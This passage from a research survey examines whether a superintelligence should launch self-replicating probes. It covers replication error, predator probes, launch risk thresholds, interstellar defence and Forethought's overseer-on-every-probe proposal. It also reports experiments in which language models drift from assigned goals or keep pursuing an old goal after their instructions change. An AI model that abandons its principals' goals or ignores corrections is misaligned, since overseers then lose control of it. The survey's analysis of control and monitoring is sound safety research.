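where *k* sets the overall speed and *S*<sub>d</sub> is the condition at which replication stops completely. Kowald sets *q* to 0.95, so that each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, and *S*<sub>d</sub> to 0.1. With *k* at 425, the first copy takes 500 years. Stars are 5 light years apart and probes fly at a hundredth of the speed of light, so each hop takes another 500 years. The time needed to explore out to *r* light years is then

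*t*(*r*) = Σ (*T*(*n*) + 500), summed from *n* = 1 to *r*/5

The expansion slows down from the start. It covers the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. It never gets past 225 light years, because after 45 generations the probes are too degraded to build anything. With perfect replication, they would have covered that distance in 45,000 years.

The limit depends heavily on *q*. If each generation loses 0.01 per cent of its function instead of 5 per cent, the same formula allows about 23,000 generations. At 5 light years per hop, that is 115,000 light years, enough to cross the galaxy. The model therefore explains an empty sky only if nearly every civilisation builds probes that copy themselves poorly.

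Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe, but thinks they would have no reason to. Kowald assumes that every civilisation has limited resources and members with finite lifespans. Long-lived animals on Earth reach 100 to 200 years, and Kowald takes a few thousand years as a generous upper limit for intelligent beings that have abolished ageing. Even perfect probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away. Distant stars also pose less of a military threat, and each additional system explored brings fewer new discoveries.

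The engineers would therefore want probes that replicate quickly. A probe that works too inaccurately never finishes a copy, while one with very high standards wastes time on extra inspections and rejected parts. Kowald expects the fastest design to lie between these extremes, at an accuracy too low to prevent the catastrophe. Engineers might choose somewhat higher accuracy to reach more stars, but never enough for unlimited replication.

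This argument applies much less to a superintelligence that expects to run for millions of years. It too has limited resources and might want its probes to replicate quickly, but a design that fails after 225 light years would leave nearly the whole galaxy unreached. Kowald's probes also wear out and stop reproducing without changing their goals, so they don't become deviant. If Kowald is right about other civilisations, error catastrophe could explain the absence of their probes even if nobody feared them, which makes it a rival to the deterrence argument.

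In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery briefly replies to Kowald by proposing several layers of error detection and correction for the probe's instructions, and precision measurement and calibration for its machinery. Calibration answers Kowald's argument, but correcting the instructions doesn't, because the errors he describes arise even when the instructions are perfect. A probe can measure its tools against standards that are the same at every star, such as the wavelength of light that a particular kind of atom emits, and correct a worn tool before using it to make another. If each new probe has to match the blueprint to within a fixed tolerance, errors don't accumulate over generations. In Kowald's model, quality would then stay near *q* instead of falling to *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. Human engineers have long used less precise machines to build more precise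 ones, so this doesn't seem to require anything exotic.

Ellery also suggests limiting the number of generations, much as the Hayflick limit caps how many times many human cells can divide. This would also end a deviant line, as long as the copying error hadn't damaged the generation counter. But probes that travel in hops of 10 light years need a limit of about 10,000 generations to cross the galaxy, which is too high to stop a deviant line in time, since its descendants could outnumber the galaxy's stars after 37 doublings. If probes were launched directly to their destinations instead, the limit could be three generations.

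### Probes that prey on probes

A probe needs refined metal and working parts, which may be easiest to get from another probe. In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed that some mutant probes would therefore become predators. The expansion might then stall in one part of the galaxy, as probes stopped exploring and instead hunted and fled from one another.

Wiley objects that the predators would have trouble catching the faithful probes. The probes move outward at full speed except when they stop to build copies, and the predators have to stop for the same reason. A ship travelling between stars at a tenth of the speed of light is hard to catch. Predators that stopped less often could overtake the faithful probes in one direction, but not in all directions at once. If a predator first appears to the east of the home star, it can't catch the probes heading west before they reach the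 far edge of the galaxy.

The predators could still leave what Wiley calls a shadow, a region beyond them that the faithful probes never reach. If enough predators arose on all sides, they could enclose the expansion, but this would require frequent mutations. There are roughly ten million stars within 1,000 light years of the Sun, so if one copy in a million had a changed goal, about ten such probes would have appeared by the time a similar region was filled. To surround the rest, they would have to be predators and be well placed. Wiley adds that several civilisations could together fill the galaxy even if predators enclosed each one.

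Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the proposal in a simulation of 500 stars, placed between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the galaxy. At each star, the numbers of prey and predators follow the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Leaving out the traffic between stars, the equations are

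d*x*/d*t* = α*x*(1 − *x*/*K*) − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*

where *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate α until they approach *K*, the most that the star can support, and predators eat them at a rate set by β. Predators multiply at a rate that depends on δ and the supply of prey, and they die off at rate γ.

In the main run, Forgan counts probes in thousands and time in millions of years, and sets α to 0.6, β to 1.33, δ and γ to 1, and *K* to 20. One star starts with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators, and the others start empty. Both populations spread along the links between neighbouring stars. At each star they rise and fall about every 9 million years, and the swings shrink until the numbers settle.

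Setting both rates of change to zero, and ignoring the small flows between stars, gives an equilibrium of about 1,000 prey and 430 predators at each star. The predators have cut the prey to a twentieth of the 20,000 that each star could support, but about half a million faithful probes remain around 500 stars.

When Forgan greatly reduced the number of probes travelling between stars, the system took 200 to 400 million years to settle but ended with similar totals. When growth rates or resource supplies differed from star to star, the populations kept oscillating. Plenty of prey survived in every case, and Forgan concluded that predators are "weak at best" as an explanation for why we see no alien probes. The model leaves out how stars move and how their raw materials run out, although Forgan thinks the materials would last too long for this to matter.

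Forgan's predators starve when they run out of prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that a mutant probe could probably still mine asteroids. A fox can't live on grass, but a predatory probe would have two sources of food. They change the equations to

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*

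where *A* is the rate at which predators multiply by mining and *B* is the rate at which prey mutate into predators. In their main example, α is 1, β is 0.5, γ is 0.2, δ is 0.1, *A* is 0.95 and *B* is 0.01, and there are 300 of each kind at the start. The units are arbitrary.

The prey die out because, with these values, their numbers fall whenever there are more than about two predators, and the predators keep multiplying even with only asteroids to eat. The total number of probes soon grows almost as fast as it would without mutation. The same happens if only one mutation event occurs, provided that the predators' mining rate *A* exceeds their death rate γ. Chen and colleagues expect the process to repeat, with new predators replacing the old ones.

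An astronomer can conclude from either model that predators don't rid the galaxy of probes. But the difference between the models matters greatly to a superintelligence deciding whether to launch, because it keeps many faithful probes in Forgan's model, while in the 2022 model the galaxy fills with machines that have replaced its own. Ellery's reply to the predator argument, that such populations oscillate instead of dying out, holds for equations like Forgan's but not for the 2022 model.

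The difference also affects advice on how to build probes. Engineers might want a code that shuts down any new probe too different from the original. Chen and colleagues advise against this if the code links a probe's ability to gather resources to its ability to recognise its own kind. A mutation might then affect both abilities and create predators that live only on the original probes, which would slow the expansion. They would rather keep the two abilities separate, so that any predators can mine for themselves and keep spreading. That makes sense if the aim is for some kind of probe to fill the galaxy, but a superintelligence that wants its own goals to spread should prefer a mutant that shuts down.

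The 2022 model probably overstates the danger from predators. It treats all the probes as one mixed population, so every predator can reach every prey, which Wiley doubts. It also assumes that predators win whenever they meet faithful probes, and the result would change if faithful probes fought back successfully. If we combine the model with Wiley's objection, faithful probes would keep advancing at the frontier while predators replaced them in the regions behind it, which would include the superintelligence's home system.

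### From accurate bits to faithful goals

Random damage to a mind seems much more likely to break it than to give it a new goal that it can pursue competently. Formation Research, a group that studies how AI could make bad regimes permanent, has considered weakening such an AI's control by adding random noise to its neural network's parameters. It expects the noise would usually make the AI less capable and less stable. A probe with a damaged network may therefore fail long before it becomes a threat.

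A goal written as an explicit formula is more fragile. Computers usually store the sign of a number in a single bit. If that bit flips in the number that sets how much a probe values paperclips, the probe may start destroying paperclips with its skill intact. But a formula is short, so the probe can store thousands of copies and check them constantly.

Checking becomes harder once the probe starts learning, because its file is supposed to change and a mismatch with the original no longer means something has gone wrong. If its design allows goals to be stored separately, the probe could keep them in a sealed part of the file and check only that part. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out conflict between probes with indexical goals, which refer to whichever probe holds them.

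Accurate copying also affects whether probes fail separately or together. Suppose an expansion makes 100 billion probes, and each copying has an independent one in a million chance of producing a deviant. The expansion will almost certainly produce about 100,000 new deviants, scattered among far more numerous faithful probes that might be able to stop them. Now suppose instead that the original design has a one in a million chance of containing a flaw that will eventually turn every probe against its maker. There will most likely be no deviants, but if there are any, there will be 100 billion. The average is 100,000 in both cases. Better copying can prevent many of the scattered failures, but it also ensures that a flaw in the original reaches every probe.

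## Models of whether to launch and how to police the probes

A superintelligence may have good reason to launch probes even if it expects some of them to turn deviant. It has to weigh what the loyal probes would gain against what the deviant ones could destroy.

*Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion in the universe?*, a question on a website for scientific speculation, argues for staying at home. Its author imagines a superintelligent "Ruler" that needs autonomous agents to work far away. Any agent clever enough to run a planet might also be clever enough to build something cleverer than itself. Even a loyal agent would have to make decisions alone if an enemy jammed its signals. The Ruler would be risking everything for a gain that might take hundreds of millions of years. The author concludes that by default the Ruler would stay and stop everyone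 else from leaving, unless it had a final goal that mattered more to it than power and security.

### How much risk is worth taking

The size of the gain depends on the goal, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose the superintelligence makes a single choice between launching and staying. Call the value of a successful expansion 1, and let *s* be the value of staying at home on the same scale. Let *p* be the chance that launching ends in ruin, meaning that deviant probes come back and destroy everything, including the home system. If ruin is worth 0, launching has an expected value of 1 − *p*, so it pays when

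*p* < 1 − *s*

An unbounded goal is one for which more is always better, such as making as many paperclips as possible. To a superintelligence with such a goal, the home system is worth only about 10<sup>−11</sup> of the galaxy, as in the toy calculation about Gans's model. Launching is then the better choice unless the chance of ruin is above 99.999999999 per cent.

A bounded goal is one that limited resources can satisfy almost completely. Suppose the superintelligence wants to keep a few billion people on its home planet happy and safe, and has already achieved 99.9 per cent of what it could ever achieve. Then *s* is 0.999, and launching is worthwhile only if the chance of ruin is below 0.1 per cent. If it had achieved only half of what it could, it should accept any risk of ruin below 50 per cent.

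These limits apply to the chance of ruin, which can be far smaller than the chance that some probe turns deviant. At the copying error rates discussed earlier, a few deviants may be almost certain even if ruin is very unlikely.

The limits on *p* fall if the deviants would do something that the superintelligence hates. If they would fill the galaxy with something as bad, by its standards, as a successful expansion is good, ruin is worth −1 instead of 0, and launching is worthwhile when *p* < (1 − *s*)/2. The limit for the unbounded goal then drops from almost 100 per cent to 50 per cent. This might apply to a superintelligence that cares about suffering, since a deviant probe could create a great deal of it.

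It isn't always obvious whether a goal is bounded. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong post about how people should divide up space, points out that a bigger mansion soon stops adding much to a person's life, but extra years might keep adding to it. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. A superintelligence that wanted only to exist for as long as possible would therefore have an unbounded goal.

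That goal is also indexical, so a distant star helps only if its resources can reach the superintelligence. In a discussion on Carl Shulman's blog Reflective Disequilibrium, one participant suggests sending matter home on slow orbits that take many millions of years. At low speeds, fusing only a moderate part of a Jupiter-like mass would provide enough energy to send the rest. The superintelligence would still have to trust the probe to send the matter.

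### What staying at home costs

The calculation so far treats home as perfectly safe. Suppose instead that there is a chance *h* of a disaster that would destroy the home system but not its colonies. Launching then pays when

*p* < 1 − *s*(1 − *h*)

If the superintelligence's goal is 99.9 per cent satisfied and it faces a 1 per cent chance of disaster at home, it should accept a risk of ruin of up to about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the earlier limit.

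Small risks add up for an agent that plans far ahead. If the home system has a one in a million chance of destruction each century, its chance of surviving a billion years is about one in 22,000. But deviants could arise at any time after a launch, so the superintelligence has to compare the danger that probes remove each century with the danger they add. The home star will also eventually stop shining, and even the Ruler question allows that the Ruler might someday move to a younger one.

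For a bounded goal, a few backups may be enough, as in Sandberg and Armstrong's archive. A superintelligence could put them at nearby stars, in machines that can repair themselves but can't build more probes. That would remove most of the danger of a local disaster without starting an endless chain of copying. Astronomers elsewhere would probably never notice the backups.

Backups are less useful against a stranger that expands. In the forum thread *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a commenter expects a superintelligence on Earth to have the advantage over one in space at first. But that advantage might not last, because a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could gather vastly more energy than anything on Earth. Likewise, a superintelligence with one star might be able to defeat a newly arrived probe, but not a neighbour that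 has spent a million years building up at thousands of stars.

### Hanson on banning colonies

In 1998, Hanson expected that somebody would always choose to go. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, explains why a central authority might stop them.

Hanson expects humans to form a strong world government within a few centuries, because human organisations keep growing and most people want more governance of big problems. Such a government might limit economic competition, population growth and changes in values. An independent colony could undo these limits, because its population could explode, its values could drift, and its industries could outcompete those at home. Colonies would also lower the status of the people at the centre. The authorities would therefore want to keep the colonies under tight control, but colonists can't wait years for permission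 to act, and giving them an equal say in government would slow every decision enormously.

The control also has to work everywhere. If the descendants of even one colony break away for good and expand aggressively, they can undo what the obedience of all the others achieved. Hanson thinks this problem gets worse as colonies become more numerous, more distant and more advanced. Suppose each settled system has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking away in any thousand years. An authority with 1,000 systems should expect about 100 breakaways in a million years. An authority with only its home system would have about a 10 per cent chance of even one. Hanson concludes that the authorities may be strongly tempted to ban colonies beyond some manageable distance.

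A commenter on the post doubts that any ban on colonies could last. The commenter writes that North Korea has the world's strictest limits on emigration, yet thousands of people escape each year, and that such a ban would have to prevent every escape forever. A superintelligence with no independent subjects would find this much easier, because it would mainly have to avoid changing its own mind.

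Hanson accepts that a ban would put a civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met a "grabby" one, Hanson's term for a civilisation that expands aggressively. Hanson argues from humanity's early appearance in the history of the universe that grabby civilisations exist and that humans would meet them in roughly a billion years. A government might easily ignore a danger that remote, especially without proof that anyone is coming, but a superintelligence that plans to exist for billions of years has less reason to do so.

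The post also suggests that if aliens are behind some UFO sightings, they must have enforced such a ban on themselves for millions of years and may be here to impose it on us. This follows from the theory but doesn't support it, since nobody has shown that any UFO is an alien craft.

### Selection at the frontier

A superintelligence that does launch has to consider which of its probes will get furthest. Hanson modelled this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up their resources, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Some seeds die on the way. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches and *A* the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip. The colony's expected number of successors at the front is then

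*G* = *N*/*A*

If *G* is greater than 1, the colonists can lose more seeds and still replace themselves. They could launch sooner or aim further away, and their descendants would pull ahead of everyone else's. Over time, colonists that do this take over the front. These colonists choose the hop length *x* and the time between generations *T* to make the speed *x*/*T* as high as possible while keeping *G* at 1 or above. In Hanson's solution, *G* is exactly 1, so on average only one of the seeds from each oasis founds a new colony.

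For example, suppose a colony takes 100 years to build 1,000 seeds. The seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those remaining are lost every 10 light years. If they travel 50 light years, about 31 survive, and the front advances 50 light years every 200 years. If they travel 100 light years, only about one survives, but the front advances 100 light years every 300 years. The more wasteful strategy wins because its front advances a third faster.

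Selection also favours tough seeds. In Hanson's model, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating. The most successful colonists spend their resources on reaching the next oasis, whatever the founders wanted them to do.

Selection could therefore make rare copying errors matter more. Suppose only one probe in a million turns deviant, but some of the deviants care only about speed. If they are faster than the faithful probes, their descendants could eventually claim most of the new stars. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies can act on those values, and that the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest to win. The superintelligence can weaken the effect by launching directly from home, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, because two or three generations leave little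 time for selection.

Shulman argues on Reflective Disequilibrium that probes can compete with the fastest colonists without giving up other goals. He compares "Locusts", which only want to expand as fast as possible, with "Eudaimonians", which want to fill star systems with happy people. The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts if they wait until they reach the most distant galaxies they can before creating happy people. Until then, their goal requires little more than the memory to store it. A probe already needs huge databases for navigation and engineering, so Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might increase its storage by one part in a billion. Most of the probe isn't storage, so the instructions might reduce its speed by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

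Over an infinite distance, even this penalty would be decisive. But because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years can be reached. Shulman thinks that variations in the distances between stars, collisions and other accidents would matter much more than losing a trillionth of the speed. Even if the true penalty were one in a million, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light years behind after 10 billion, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

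The Eudaimonians would also waste resources on speed at first, because reaching more galaxies lets them help more people in the end. Once few unclaimed stars remain, they would have no reason to keep wasting resources this way. Hanson agreed in the comments that this could work for colonists who start with a large share of the front, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reply pointed out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

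A delay this long makes it harder to check whether the probes are loyal. During the race, a loyal probe and a Locust do nearly the same things. A superintelligence might receive reassuring reports for millions of years before learning that a line of probes no longer valued happy people, and by then those probes would control the stars.

### Attack and defence between stars

A deviant probe is a mortal threat, rather than a nuisance, only if it can successfully attack the home system. Rob Wiblin of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours has summarised AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of war between two neighbouring galaxies. In the scenario, each civilisation uses the energy of every star in its galaxy and has reached the limits of technology. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage.

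The fastest weapon is a laser. If every star in a galaxy powered one, the combined beam could deliver 10<sup>35</sup> watts, enough to blow the Earth apart almost instantly. The target gets no warning, since no signal can outrun the beam. But an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can therefore hit a star or a planet, whose position is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.

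A projectile travelling at close to the speed of light can steer towards its target, but the defender may see it coming. If it comes from Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light, a defender who notices the launch has about 250,000 years' warning. A small push from a laser is enough to make the projectile miss, and this takes far less energy than the attacker used to launch it.

Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's explanation that invasion ships can't count on finding equipment to stop them when they arrive, so they have to carry fuel for braking, and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. If a ship's exhaust leaves at a twentieth of the speed of light, the ship has to be about 7 times as heavy before braking as after to stop from a tenth of the speed of light, and about 55 times as heavy to stop from a fifth. Wiblin adds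 that the exhaust would reveal the ships for thousands of years.

The details of this analysis are open to dispute. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review, finds an error of ten orders of magnitude in Millidge's treatment of how laser beams spread, although it allows that the overall conclusion may survive. The spreading matters even more when the analysis moves from galaxies to stars. To focus a laser on a spot, a mirror has to be roughly this wide:

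wavelength × distance / width of the spot

For a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre and a spot as wide as the Earth, the mirror has to be nearly 2 million kilometres wide, wider than the Sun, if the target is as far away as Andromeda. For a target 1,000 light years away it needs to be only about 740 kilometres wide, and for one as far away as Proxima Centauri, about 3 kilometres.

A deviant probe that had taken over a nearby star could aim a laser at the home planet quite easily. With the full output of a star like the Sun, the laser would take several days to blow the planet apart, but much less time to ruin anything on the surface. Projectiles launched from nearby would also give less warning. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, a projectile from 1,000 light years away would arrive 111 years after the light from its launch, while one from Proxima would arrive less than six months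 after.

Moving would still make a habitat harder to hit. If it changed its speed by one metre per second, a beam aimed at its expected position from 1,000 light years away could miss by 60 million kilometres. A beam from Proxima could miss by about 265,000 kilometres, some 20 times the width of the Earth. Wiblin recommends that a civilisation spread out among billions of moving habitats instead of staying near its stars and planets. A superintelligence could do this around its own star, but if the habitats were a light year apart, a message between them would take a year. Even without leaving its home star, it would then have to trust successors that it couldn't supervise closely.

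Distance protects deviants too. A probe that turns deviant at its own star can defend itself with the mines and factories around it, so the superintelligence would have trouble taking the star back. If defence is much easier than attack, a superintelligence loses resources to deviant probes, but its chance of ruin is close to zero. Launching is then worthwhile for almost any superintelligence that isn't disgusted by what the deviants might do with their stars. Wiblin also expects whoever reaches a galaxy first to keep it, which increases the loss from waiting.

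Loyal probes could help contain the deviants without conquering them. Where loyal probes already hold every star, a new deviant would have to fight to expand, but at the frontier it could move on to the next empty star before any loyal probe got there. Containment should therefore work better if the superintelligence launches probes to all the stars at nearly the same time, leaving few empty ones for a deviant to claim.

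There might be no defence against some weapons, such as vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Nobody knows whether this can happen. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately. If so, a deviant at any star within reach could destroy the home system, and the chance of ruin could approach the chance that at least one deviant is able to do this and wants to. Staying at home would not protect a civilisation if another civilisation triggered vacuum decay.

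### An overseer on every probe

Forethought, a research organisation, published its proposal for preventing such disasters in August 2026. The idea had appeared the month before in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) offered the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The supplement, on who should own and govern space, suggests in passing that every probe to another star might have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the new colony from seizing resources that belong to others. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose nightwatchman state protects people and their property and does little else. Forethought notes that others had discussed similar ideas earlier.

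Forethought starts from the premise that punishment fails over long distances. If someone conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years, and may then prefer to strengthen their own defences. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires on Earth have held together when messages took up to about three months. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long. Forethought therefore wants an authority in every system that can prevent the worst crimes, such as seizing other people's property, destroying the universe and creating astronomical amounts of suffering. It also wants to stop a race in which colonists burn up whole stars to reach new ones slightly sooner.

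The proposal has these rules:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries an overseer. Launches may have to wait until people have chosen its rules carefully and know more about what physics allows. Forethought would in principle exempt very slow probes and those that can't replicate, but thinks it would be reckless to send capable probes first and overseers later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower them.
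2. The overseer keeps a decisive advantage over everyone else in the colony. It may have to watch industry and the creation of any new superintelligence, which must either be aligned with the overseer or be unable to interfere with it.
3. No probe may leave the colony without its own copy of the overseer, or in breach of the rules against racing.
4. The overseer prevents prohibited activities. For this, it or a delegate it trusts probably has to inspect how the colony uses computers and other resources.
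5. People in different systems can ask their overseers to enforce a contract. Otherwise, someone in Andromeda could break a promise to someone on Earth and enjoy the benefits for 2 million years before the news arrived.
6. The overseer might also collect taxes and pay for public goods, such as research or defence against aliens.
7. Legitimate authorities can update its rules, for example after a vote or the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe. As the universe expands, the most distant colonies will eventually stop receiving these updates.

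Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be well below one. For the Milky Way's 100 billion stars alone, each overseer's chance of ever failing would have to be well below one in 100 billion. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software (software mathematically proven to behave as specified) might make this possible.

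It also lists serious drawbacks. The rules might make a mistake permanent. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could stop moral and social progress, but rogue colonists will find a way around them if they are too narrow or too easy to change. The surveillance would probably have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial site, and some people would consider any such future less free and less valuable. Forethought suggests that the overseers could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had permanently separated the galaxies. A disaster in one galaxy couldn't then spread to the others, but the separation wouldn't prevent suffering within that galaxy.

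Identical overseers would also share the same bugs. Using several designs reduces the danger that all of them fail, but increases the danger that at least one does. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every overseer fails. With ten, there is almost no chance that they all fail, but about a 10 per cent chance that at least one does. Ten designs are better if a rogue star can harm only itself, but one is safer if a single rogue star can trigger vacuum decay.

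### Who oversees the overseer?

Forethought wrote its proposal for human settlers, who would have their own goals and a claim to pursue them. The overseer lets them live as they like while ruling out a few terrible acts. A superintelligence has no settlers to accommodate, so it lacks this reason to put two minds on its probe. If it can build an overseer it trusts for a billion years, it could let that overseer run the probe.

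A separate overseer might still help if its job is easier to specify than the superintelligence's whole goal. "Never attack the home system" is simpler than "fill this galaxy with good music". It is also a rule that must hold at every moment, and Fallenstein's endless sequence of proof systems can handle rules of that form. The overseer could stay mostly fixed while the probe's working mind learned and changed. Finnveden and colleagues' methods would require similar onboard supervisors.

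Even a narrow job can be hard to define. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an overseer for Earth that would warn a country not to invade its neighbour and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. The paper says it would be unclear in some edge cases whether the overseer should act, and that exceptions might be made to win the support of major powers. An Alignment Forum comment on *AI 2040* quotes the space supplement as saying that a superintelligence might have to think hard to find the exact limits of its ban on torture and slavery. A superintelligence that writes rules only for its own probes doesn't have to bargain with major powers, but it still has to decide what counts as an attack, since a probe that redirects a comet may just be mining.

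To keep its decisive advantage, the overseer must also either improve as the minds around it improve or stop them from improving. If it improves by building a more capable version of itself, it has to align that version, which is the successor alignment problem again, at a distant star and without help from home. If it forbids improvement, the colony may fall behind a stranger that allowed it.

How much an overseer helps depends on how it fails. In another illustration, let *a* be the chance that a probe's working mind turns deviant, *b* the chance that its overseer stops working without doing any harm, and *c* the chance that the overseer itself turns deviant. If these failures are independent and rare, the chance of losing control of the star is about

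*ab* + *c*

Suppose *a* and *b* are each one in a million. If overseers never turned deviant, the expected loss would be about 0.1 stars out of the galaxy's 10<sup>11</sup>, compared with 100,000 without overseers. But if *c* is also one in a million, the overseers alone would cause the loss of about 100,000 stars, so the superintelligence would gain nothing by using them. A deviant overseer is especially dangerous because its decisive advantage lets it defeat even a loyal probe.

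The proposal therefore moves the problem of successor alignment to the overseers, and it helps only if they are less likely to turn deviant than the probes they watch. There is good reason to expect this, because overseers have a narrow, stable job. It is harder to ensure that overseers and probes fail independently, because the same superintelligence designs both and could make the same mistake in each.

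A commenter on the forum copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* recommends experimenting before anyone leaves the solar system. People would increase their resources tenfold at each step and see what went wrong before taking the next. A superintelligence could test probes and overseers this way around its own star, where it can still intervene within hours or days. Forethought considers strong guarantees essential, and would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could be sure that the overseers would enforce only their narrow rules.

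## Experiments with present AI systems

Nobody can test a superintelligence's probes, but today's AI systems do small versions of what a probe would have to do. They work for long stretches without supervision, train other models, and run as thousands of copies that read one another's work. Most of the relevant experiments use language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and then further trained to follow instructions. Researchers call a language model an agent when it can use tools and act over many steps.

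Present AI systems differ from a superintelligence in ways that limit what the experiments can prove. People trained them, and in most of the experiments people also supply the goal as a written instruction. They lack full access to their own workings, so they can't check their goals by reading their own parameters. They are also far less capable, so even if one of them loses its goal, a superintelligence might know how to keep its own. Successes are somewhat more informative, because a superintelligence should also be able to use any method that works with today's tools. However, the minds it has to align may be much harder to work with.

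### Holding a goal through a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the model one aim, such as keeping carbon emissions low. Emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about successful competitors then pushed it towards a conflicting aim, such as profit, without ever ordering it to switch. Each aim called for different stocks, so the researchers could measure goal drift from the purchases alone:

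drift = φ<sub>b</sub> − φ<sub>e</sub>

Here φ<sub>b</sub> is the share of its budget that the model put into the right stocks without pressure, and φ<sub>e</sub> is the share under pressure. A model whose share fell from 80 per cent to 60 per cent would score 0.2.

All four models drifted to some extent. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when simply told to minimise emissions. They drifted much less when also told that this was their only goal. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting, over more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

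In another test, models had to pursue the second aim for a while as a means to the first, and then switch back. The longer they pursued the second aim, the more they drifted afterwards. This is worrying for plans like that of Shulman's Eudaimonians, who would race for galaxies for billions of years before creating any happy people. Arike and colleagues found evidence that pattern-matching contributes to drift, with a model becoming more likely to continue patterns in its past actions as the record of them grows.

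Newer models drift much less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all of them kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. But each model had only ten runs, or 300 steps in total. Even if every step were independent and none showed any drift, that would only rule out rates above about one drift per hundred steps. A probe that has to work alone for ten thousand years needs a far lower rate.

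Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. They had the correct goal in their instructions and the full record of GPT-4o mini's actions. Two of them, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally drifted further from the goal. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer version with a change of goal partway through, most models understood what they should now be doing and spent new money accordingly, but didn't sell the wrong stocks they had inherited.

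This is a problem for Finnveden and colleagues' idea of consulting a fresh copy of the original mind. If the probe has drifted and the fresh copy learns about the situation from the probe's own log, the copy might continue the drift. Giving the copy a short summary written by an independent monitor might be safer.

A model can also keep pursuing an old goal because of its own history. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A probe that behaved this way might ignore genuine corrections from home as well as forged orders.

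All these goals were sentences in a prompt, where other text could weaken their influence. A superintelligence whose goals are built into its parameters may not have this weakness, so the experiments are more relevant to probes that receive their mission as instructions.

### Traits that pass from model to model

A superintelligence that needs an adapted copy of itself might use its own outputs to train one. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such training can pass on traits that don't appear in the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers. Although the numbers contain no reference to cats, the student sometimes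 shows a preference for cats too.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this worked only if the teacher and student had started as the same model, or as models that behaved very similarly. A theorem of theirs helps to explain why, and a simplified version needs only a little calculus. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in them, Δ<sub>teacher</sub>. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how each parameter affects the model's output on some piece of text. The teacher's output on that text then shifts by about *J*Δ<sub>teacher</sub>. If the student takes a small training step towards imitating this output, its parameters change by

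Δ<sub>student</sub> = η *J*ᵀ*J* Δ<sub>teacher</sub>

where η is the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is the transpose of *J*, which turns a wanted change in output into changes in parameters. The overlap between the two changes is

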